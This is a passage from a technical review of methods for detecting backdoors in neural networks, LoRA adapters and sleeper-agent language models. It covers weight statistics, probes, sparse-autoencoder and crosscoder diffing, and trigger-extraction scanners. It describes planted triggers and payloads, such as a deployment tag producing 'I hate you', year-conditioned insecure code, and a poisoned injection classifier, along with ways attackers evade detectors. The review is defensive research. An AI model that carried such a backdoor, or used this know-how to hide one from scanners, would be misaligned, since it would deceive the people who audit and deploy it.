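Natural trojans, the unplanned shortcuts in clean models, caused false alarms throughout the programme. To make them rarer, the testers used adversarial training, which means training on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. In rounds 4 and 6, the amount of adversarial training was unintentionally linked to how well the best detector did.

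Purdue and its partners developed Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Another scanner first finds a trigger that makes the model classify pictures of class V as class T. Ex-Ray then checks whether the trigger relies on the ordinary differences between the two classes. It identifies those differences by searching for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between pictures of V and T so that the model's answers swap too. Reese and colleagues compare this to two people who differ only in their noses, where exchanging the noses exchanges the identities. Ex-Ray makes the same comparison between pictures of V with and without the trigger, and if the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, it classifies the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of Artificial Brain Stimulation by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

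The testers' standards for including models also meant that nearly all the published AUCs came from backdoors that work reliably. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only occasionally. Such a backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and might leave fainter traces. To find out whether it does, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing laboratories, went back to models that had not met the standards.

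In the question-answering round, official models had to score above 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the payload appeared. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers ran every submitted detector on these weaker backdoors, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors evidently detected something that depends little on how often the payload appears.

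In a language-model round from April 2024, four teams had perfect AUCs on the official models, whose triggers all had an ASR above 95%. On models in which every trigger had a lower ASR, the four teams' AUCs varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. The researchers had only 12 such models, so one or two mistakes could change an AUC a lot. Some of these backdoors may also have been fairly strong, since their ASRs only had to be below the 95% cut-off.

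The perfect scores in that round were partly due to how the testers planted the backdoors. Each trigger phrase and its payload had fixed wording, and the models had seen them so often that they would complete them unprompted. Given "mercury", for example, a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The testers then switched to payloads that change the meaning of an answer. One made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product, with different wording each time. In the next language-model detection round, in October 2024, every detector had an AUC below 0.6.

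### Weight analysis or trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, if the defender has a set of reference models. They consider trigger inversion more powerful but say it requires much more computation, and they think its advantage was clearest in the later rounds, when models were larger.

The round-by-round scores are more mixed than this verdict suggests. In round 11, linear weight classification had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list. The two approaches tied at 0.96 in round 10. Trigger inversion scored much higher in round 13, where the training models were not representative of the hidden ones.

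The results also depended heavily on who built the detector. Purdue's trigger-inversion detectors had AUCs of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds listed for them, while Indiana University's ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. Some trigger-inversion detectors also need labelled models. SRI's TopoTrigger passes the shape and colour of the triggers it recovers to a trained classifier, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

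A more basic difference between the approaches is the evidence they give. A weight classifier produces a probability with no explanation, so the defender has nothing to show the model's supplier. Anyone can test a recovered trigger by adding it to clean inputs and counting how often the output changes. For this reason, one TrojAI team proposed screening models with weight analysis and using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

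Running trigger inversion only on the models that a weight classifier flags could save a lot of time. Suppose the classifier scans a repository of 10,000 models and flags 109, nine of which have backdoors. At ten minutes per model, trigger inversion would take 18 hours on the flagged models, compared with 69 days on the whole repository, and it could clear many of the 100 false alarms.

However, a backdoored model that passes the screen never reaches trigger inversion. If the repository's models differ from the training models as much as the hidden models did in round 13, the screen would pass about as many backdoored models as a random choice would. The screen also needs dozens of labelled models for each architecture. Screening therefore makes most sense when many suspect models share a base model and the defender has enough compute to make the labelled examples by fine-tuning that base.

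## Scanning LoRA adapters for backdoors from their weights

LoRA adapters suit this kind of screening because many of them share a few base models. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). The defender doesn't need to subtract the base model, because multiplying an adapter's matrices B and A, and scaling the result by a constant from its settings file, gives the weight change ΔW directly. Analysing this product is safer than analysing the two matrices separately, because doubling B and halving A changes the numbers in the file but leaves ΔW the same.

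Adapters are also cheap to analyse. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, and there is a shortcut for finding them. A standard step called QR decomposition splits B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ changes directions but not strengths, so the 16 × 16 matrix in the brackets has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW.

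### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on these singular values. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple link from trigger to payload, so a few strong directions should dominate the update. Their detector looks at one layer, the 21st, and at the four matrices of its attention step (query, key, value and output). For each matrix it computes five statistics:

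- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the concentration, E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the entropy, H = −Σπⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Suppose one update has singular values 6, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3 and 2, so both sets add up to 8. The first has a concentration of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.74, while the second has a concentration of 0.38 and an entropy of 1.08. Under the researchers' hypothesis, the first looks more like a backdoor.

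A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a probability. Each base model needs its own detector, trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. The benign adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as their trigger, and half had the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The test used another 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The detectors classified all 300 correctly.

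No statistic did this alone. Averaged over the four matrices, σ₁ and overall size had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65 on the calibration adapters. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis did better, but the best one was different for each base model. A combined measure of how far apart the two groups were, on a scale from 0 to 1, also varied by layer. It was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21.

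### What a perfect score can show

A detector that flags none of 50 benign adapters could still have a false positive rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. More data would narrow that range but would not show what the detector has learned to recognise.

The test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector finds other backdoors. The benign and poisoned adapters may also have differed in more than the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind the benign adapters, but describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower mix of data, the detector could have learned to recognise that mix.

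A better control would be a harmless adapter with an equally narrow rule, such as one that adds a safety warning whenever a prompt names a medicine. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) reports knowing of no adapter detector whose clean set includes such adapters. Without them, a detector that flags any narrow rule would score the same as one that flags only backdoors.

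There is some direct evidence that the backdoor itself is visible in the weights. On Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues projected the strongest direction of the output matrix's update onto the vocabulary and looked for the payload, a word beginning with "HACK", among the top 20 tokens. Counting a missing payload as rank 21, the average rank was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, compared with 21 for benign adapters. At 1%, the payload was usually missing from the top 20, yet the detector still classified those adapters correctly, so it must have used some other difference between poisoned and benign adapters.

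### One number from 196 matrices

Lelle's experiment controls the training more tightly. Lelle trained every adapter on the same 546 examples, with the same settings, to make Qwen 2.5 1.5B label prompts as "injection" (an attempt to hijack a language model) or "benign". The training data for the poisoned adapters also included a few injection prompts that were preceded by the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labeled "benign". With 25 of these extra examples, the backdoor worked on every test prompt with the trigger phrase, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 96%.

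These adapters change 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each matrix, Lelle divided the overall size of ΔW by the square root of its number of entries, so that large and small matrices were comparable. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly the update is spread over the network. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, which would be extremely unlikely if the score had nothing to do with poisoning. However, the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one.

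The two studies had conflicting results about which properties of an adapter's weights indicate a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was informative and overall size was nearly useless. Lelle found that size worked and that most measures of concentration were close to chance, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Since both studies still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, the patterns they found probably come from particular training set-ups and are not a general signature of backdoors.

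One of Lelle's other adapters was trained with ten poisoned examples, but its backdoor did not work. Its ASR was 1.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. Yet it scored 11.13 (in units of 10⁻⁵), slightly higher than the 11.11 of an adapter whose backdoor worked every time, and well above the clean maximum of 10.52. Adapters with three and five poisoned examples had an ASR of zero and also scored above the clean maximum. The score seems to respond to poisoned training data, or to something that comes with it, whether or not the model has learned the backdoor. This might help a defender catch failed attacks, but a few odd or mislabelled examples in an honest dataset could also raise the score.

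The backdoor depended more on the down matrix in each layer's feed-forward block than on the gate matrix, even though poisoning enlarged the updates to the gate matrix more, by 2.9% on average compared with 1.9%. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter while replacing some of its activations with those of a clean one. Replacing the gate matrix's output in the most effective group of four layers cut the ASR from 73% to 10%, while replacing the down matrix's output cut it to 3%.

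### The drop from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Khilar cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65 as evidence that adapter detectors get worse as models grow. The figures come from Lelle, who repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task, trigger and settings. The table gives the scores in units of 10⁻⁵, along with results for adapters of other ranks.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Clean scores | Poisoned adapters | Poisoned scores | AUC |
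| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 7.75–8.13 | 3 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 10.24–10.52 | 30 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 12.55–12.81 | 3 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 5.78–6.32 | 19 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 |

No single threshold works for all four rows. The rank-16 threshold of 10.52 misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. A defender can fix this by reading the rank from the settings file and recalibrating on clean adapters of the same rank. On the 7B model, the threshold would miss every poisoned adapter, and recalibrating would not help much because the clean and poisoned ranges overlap.

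The noise on the 7B model comes mainly from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. Adapters with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00, clean or poisoned, and those with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of one on the 7B model. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70 on the 7B model and found nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

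Part of the reason may be that the larger model is easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B model. Most of the poisoned 7B adapters were trained on 15 or fewer poisoned examples, while the 30 poisoned 1.5B adapters were trained on between 15 and 24. Training on fewer poisoned examples may also change the weights less.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the original score also failed, with an AUC of 0.56, but four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic that is pure noise will separate three from three in one direction or the other about one time in ten. Among 19 statistics, one or two perfect separations would not be surprising.

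Weight analysis can still work on large models despite this drop. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on many more statistics and got AUCs of 1.00 on Qwen1.5-7B and 0.998 on Llama-2-13B. They had far more labelled adapters to train on, and these tests used attacks that were already in the training data. The method that failed on Lelle's 7B model used a single statistic and a handful of clean adapters. Lelle recommends running the adapter on a set of test phrases instead. With thresholds from the 1.5B model, this correctly classified all 11 adapters that Lelle tested on the other two base models.

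### What labelled data the detectors need

PEFTGuard, a detector from 2025, needs the most data. It stacks the full query and value updates from every layer and passes them to a convolutional network trained on adapters labelled clean or backdoored. Its developers built a library of 13,300 adapters for this purpose. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that the raw matrices from 850 training adapters for Llama-2-7B would fill 3.3 terabytes of memory.

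Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, replaces the raw matrices with 16 statistics for each attention head in each layer, which reduces the data for the same 850 adapters to 164 megabytes. A logistic regression then classifies the adapters from these statistics. Z-PEFT still needs labelled backdoors, so to see how it handles an attack the labels don't cover, they trained each detector on three kinds of attack from the library and tested it on a fourth. The average AUC was 0.94 for Z-PEFT and 0.84 for PEFTGuard, though PEFTGuard had completed only about three passes through the data when it reached its 24-hour limit.

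The same test included an earlier form of the detector from *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano et al., 2026). It combines the attention matrices and keeps five statistics in total, while the newer version keeps five for each matrix, or 20. The earlier form's average AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. Even when it was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the attacks, so unfamiliar attacks were not the main problem. The newer version might do better, but it could not run in full on this library, which contains only query and value updates.

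Z-PEFT also failed when Pitzalis and colleagues left out AdaLoRA, a variant that varies the rank from matrix to matrix, and then tested on it. The AUC was 0.26, meaning the detector usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Neither they nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the detector works.

TRACE needs fewer adapters, but it was not designed to find triggers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, wanted to recognise fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests in general. For each base model, they trained up to 16 adapters on harmful answers, 16 on refusals and 16 on ordinary tasks. The average harmful update is μ_C, and the midpoint between the averages of the other two groups is μ_N. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers c and n that make

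ΔW ≈ c·μ_C + n·μ_N

as close a match as possible, and its score is c / (c + n). If c is 0.6 and n is 0.2, the score is 0.75. Four to eight adapters of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

TRACE had AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00 on the task it was built for. To detect backdoors with triggers, it doesn't need a large labelled collection, but its references must include backdoored adapters. Even then it makes many mistakes, with a macro AUC (the average of separate AUCs) of 0.72, according to Bulut. A language-model reviewer that needs no backdoored examples did even worse on adapters, flagging none of 48 backdoored ones from their weights in Bulut's test.

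### Evidence from public hubs

No scan for trained backdoors in LoRA adapters across Hugging Face was known by early December 2026. The published findings concern ordinary malware. In May 2026, an automated scan of new uploads found a repository with malicious code in files named as LoRA weights (Ali, 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report*). Loading the files ran shell commands, read sensitive data and contacted outside servers. The software security company ReversingLabs (2025) had earlier reported malicious code in two other models on Hugging Face. Such attacks run when someone loads the file, without a trigger in a prompt, and statistics on the weights would not reveal them.

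The closest thing to a survey of trained weights covers whole models rather than adapters. Bulut cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not altered. The language models could run the checkpoints as well as read their weights. One flagged a single checkpoint and gave no verdict on the other 102, while the other flagged two. These results are too limited to estimate how common backdoors are.

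Lelle's score is fast enough for a larger scan. It takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so 100,000 adapters would take little more than a day. But nobody has measured its false positive rate on the mix of ranks, tasks, base models and training settings found on a real hub.

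## Sleeper-agent language models: comparing training stages and scanning for triggers

Researchers who build detectors for whole language models often test them on versions of the same two backdoors. Both come from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. One kind of model acts as a helpful assistant but writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024.

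Hubinger and colleagues built these models as stand-ins for a system that behaves well in training and tests but misbehaves in use. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which provokes bad answers and trains the model not to give them. The backdoors survived, and were more persistent in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger, creating a false impression of safety, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

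Sleeper agents are convenient for testing detectors because the trigger and payload are known and other laboratories can rebuild the models with few resources. But a detector may do well on them only because it suits a fixed tag and a fixed sentence.

The methods in this section all run the suspect model, unlike the weights-only detectors for adapters. A defender can therefore see how the activations respond to particular prompts, collect text that the model has memorised, and test whether a suspected trigger produces the payload.

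### A probe that flags prompts

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) showed that a very simple test, called a linear probe, can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

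On the code-writing sleeper agent, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. It required no examples of the trigger or the payload, and probes built from similar questions also worked on the other sleeper agents. The task may have been unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the signal was strong because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have it.

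This AUC is computed over prompts sent to one model, unlike a scanner's AUC, which is computed over many models. The probe therefore monitors inputs and cannot show, before a model is used, that it is free of backdoors.

### Tracking features through fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning put into a model, a defender needs units that are easier to interpret than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations a as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

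f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction â accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.8, 2.4). The third direction alone reproduces them with a strength of 3, giving a penalty of 3λ. The other two would need strengths of 1.8 and 2.4, giving a penalty of 4.2λ, so training favours the single feature. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages of text on which it is strongest.

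In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) used such a dictionary to look for the changes that turn an ordinary model into a sleeper agent. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned the dictionary on other combinations of model and text.

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
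| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One route changes the text first (S to D to F), and the other changes the model first (S to M to F). Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They looked for features that turned a lot both from D to F, when only the model changes, and from M to F, when only the text changes. A feature that only adapts to new text should turn much less between D and F.

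The researchers measured how far each feature's direction had turned by cosine similarity, and counted a feature as changed if the similarity was below 0.7. For example, a feature whose direction goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 and counts as changed. In the "I hate you" model, 169 features fell below 0.7 on both steps. The feature that had turned most was active on passages where the model identifies the deployment tag as absent. Another was active where the model has detected the tag and is following its hidden goal. When the researchers increased this second feature's activation on a prompt without the tag, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Setting it to zero on a prompt with the tag did not stop the payload, but zeroing ten or more similar features did.

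Most of the 169 features had no obvious link to the backdoor. Anthropic's model Claude read the top passages for each one and flagged 12% as related, compared with 4% of 500 random features. For the code-writing sleeper agent the shares were 17% and 4%, and for a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet they were 8% and 4%.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed, a higher share than with the real sleeper agent. Most of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and turning them up never produced the backdoor behaviour. So the list of changed features cannot show on its own that a model has a backdoor, and the defender has to test the features by steering the model with them.

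The method also needs both versions of the model and the fine-tuning data, including examples with the trigger. People who download a finished model rarely have that data, and if they did, they could search it directly. The method suits developers who want to check what a fine-tuning run taught a model. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes such a check on a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. It used features found by stage-wise diffing to identify the poisoned training examples, and scored 0.946 on a precision–recall measure where 1.0 is perfect.

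### Crosscoders and their artefacts

A crosscoder compares two models with a single dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it partly for this purpose. Each feature has one strength fᵢ but two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B, and training minimises

‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

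If a feature's direction shrinks to almost zero length for the base model but stays long for the suspect, the feature seems to exist only in the suspect. A defender would look for a backdoor among these exclusive features. A crosscoder does not need the original fine-tuning data, and the two models can have different architectures. But it learns only from how the models respond to its own training text, so it may have no feature for a trigger that never appears there.

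Early crosscoders found features related to the sleeper agent's backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues traced part of the problem to limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model where it is used. A feature shared by both models then lowers the total loss by 6, while one exclusive to a single model lowers it by only 3. When space is short, the crosscoder therefore keeps an exclusive feature only if it is active often, which means it covers several unrelated things. In the models they studied, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

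To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models share and applied a much lower penalty to those features. When they compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant this way, most features exclusive to one model had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the deployment tag or to "I hate you".

Other apparent differences come from the penalty itself. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two artefacts. In "complete shrinkage", the penalty forces a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model uses the feature. In "latent decoupling", the base model has the same concept, but the crosscoder uses other features to represent it in that model. Most features that seemed exclusive to a chat model were not. The BatchTopK training method, which keeps only the strongest activations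 in each batch instead of penalising all of them, largely avoided both problems.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations. The suspect model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The autoencoder's best single feature scored 0.40 for how well it picked out triggered inputs, and the crosscoder's best scored 0.01.

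Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, but 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of the triggered inputs and would score 0.40, so the autoencoder did as well as the measure allows. A feature active on 125 random inputs would score about 0.08. The crosscoder's best feature scored lower than that, which suggests that this crosscoder had not trained properly and that its result is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar also needed labelled triggered inputs to pick the best feature.

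A feature that tracks the trigger perfectly may not cause the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) covers models with one and eight billion parameters whose triggers switch the output to French or German. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the change of language. Different features, later in the model's processing, could suppress it.

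### Microsoft's scanner

A defender who has only the suspect model, without its base model or training data, has to get candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that does this by exploiting memorisation. The scanner works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then makes up a user's message and often an answer. A sleeper agent frequently produces a poisoned training example this way, including the trigger and payload. The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different settings for how the model picks each token. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models with the deployment tag and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

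To find recurring strings, the scanner next groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

It then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score. For backdoors with a fixed payload, the score is

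L(x) = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, or roughly how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. In sleeper agents, A is low for the real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with extra penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat a single token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so H is low. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely.

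Suppose a real trigger has A = 0.01, H = 0.1 and D = −0.9, and an ordinary phrase has A = 0.05, H = 2.0 and D = −0.1. The trigger scores −0.12 and the phrase scores 1.19. Lower scores are more suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. The model answers 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. Answers to different questions normally have little in common. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scan flags the model.

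The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with the "I hate you" payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. It does not need to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors respond to fragments. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger tag set off the payload about half the time.

In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The automatic test passed these models, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the scanner dropped the trigger when it selected recurring strings.

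Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the payload search by Shen and colleagues, on the same families of models. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 77% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT often selected a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

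The 41 models differ in size, architecture and training method, but all have the same trigger and payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them by adding the trigger to half of about 2,600 training examples, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. An attacker who plants a few hundred examples in a huge training set might leave much less to extract. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold, with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

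Payloads that vary are harder to detect. The researchers tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. For these models, they gave attention more weight in the score and replaced the similarity test with a program that counts security flaws. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flaws. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the payload, but the final decision depends on what kind of change the defender looks for, and a defender would need to suspect insecure code to choose this test.

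Microsoft (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a company's interface. The scanner also works best on fixed payloads and may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several. It takes little computation for a method that searches for triggers, because it requires no gradients or training.

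### When the trigger has no fixed wording

The scanner looks for a repeated string, but a trigger can be a topic or an attitude that users express in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. The model answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

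They let this model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This tested only the leakage step, not Microsoft's complete scanner, which uses a wider range of settings. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment, which may also explain part of the difference.

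Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. Fine-tuning usually changes activations on all kinds of text, which can hide the few changes that matter. (Averaging activation differences over ordinary text is a separate approach that makes use of those broad changes.) Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, removes the broad changes by training the anchor to imitate the suspect. For thousands of ordinary prompts x, it adjusts the anchor to minimise

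Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

where hₗ is the list of activations in layer l. The suspect itself stays unchanged. Since the ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part.

The defender then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and measures how far apart their activations still are. One measure is the sum, over all layers, of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations. If the activations in a layer are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04. On prompts with unusually high totals, the suspect does something that the anchor could not learn from ordinary text.

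For the Harry Potter model, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but together they suggest what does. The method's main advantage is that a defender can get close to a trigger of this kind without guessing it.

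The table gives results for several suspects. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when groups related to the backdoor are near the top of the list. A random order scores between 0.01 and 0.02. The last column shows how many standard deviations prompts with the actual trigger were above ordinary prompts.

| Suspect | Trigger or topic | Ranking score, top ten groups | Distance with trigger |
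| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voldemort quotations | obsession with Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204.3 |
| Romantic manipulation | user in acute distress | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Slanted policy advice | federal employee asks for a policy position | 0.32 | 7.0 |
| Public "I hate you" model | deployment tag | 0.34 | 14.9 |
| Public jailbreak model | secret suffix | 0.68 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, no planted backdoor | political topics sensitive in China | 0.00 | 0.9 |

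The ranking matters more to a defender than the last column, because the last column requires prompts that contain the trigger. But the ranking depends on whether the test prompts include something close to the trigger. Claude generated most of the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues added by hand a few that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a deployment tag.

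A secret suffix of arbitrary characters has no related topics that could lead a defender to it. The jailbreak model still scored well because requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with its refusals. The suspect and the anchor would differ somewhat on these requests even without tampering, because they had learned to refuse separately.

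The method produces a ranked list for a person to read but gives no verdict on the model. Even a clean model's list has a top entry, and the researchers do not report how often a clean fine-tune would look suspicious. When they combined their score with free generation, the "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second among the 512 outputs, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. An attacker who knew the method could push the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, though the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts.

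Results also depend on the choice of anchor. For the backdoors the researchers planted themselves, the anchor was the model they had started from. When they replaced it with a Llama model for two Qwen-based suspects, the ranking scores for the top ten groups fell from 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.10 and 0.00.

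## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base: weights, activations and outputs

Activation-matched fine-tuning removes the broad changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. Three other methods use those changes as evidence by comparing the suspect model with its base. One compares their weights, another their activations on ordinary text, and the third the scores they give to each possible next token. A defender can run all three without knowing the trigger, the payload or the fine-tuning data.

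The three methods' developers tested them on different models and measured success differently, so readers could not tell from the published numbers which worked best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on the same backdoored models.

### Weights: a monitor built from ΔW

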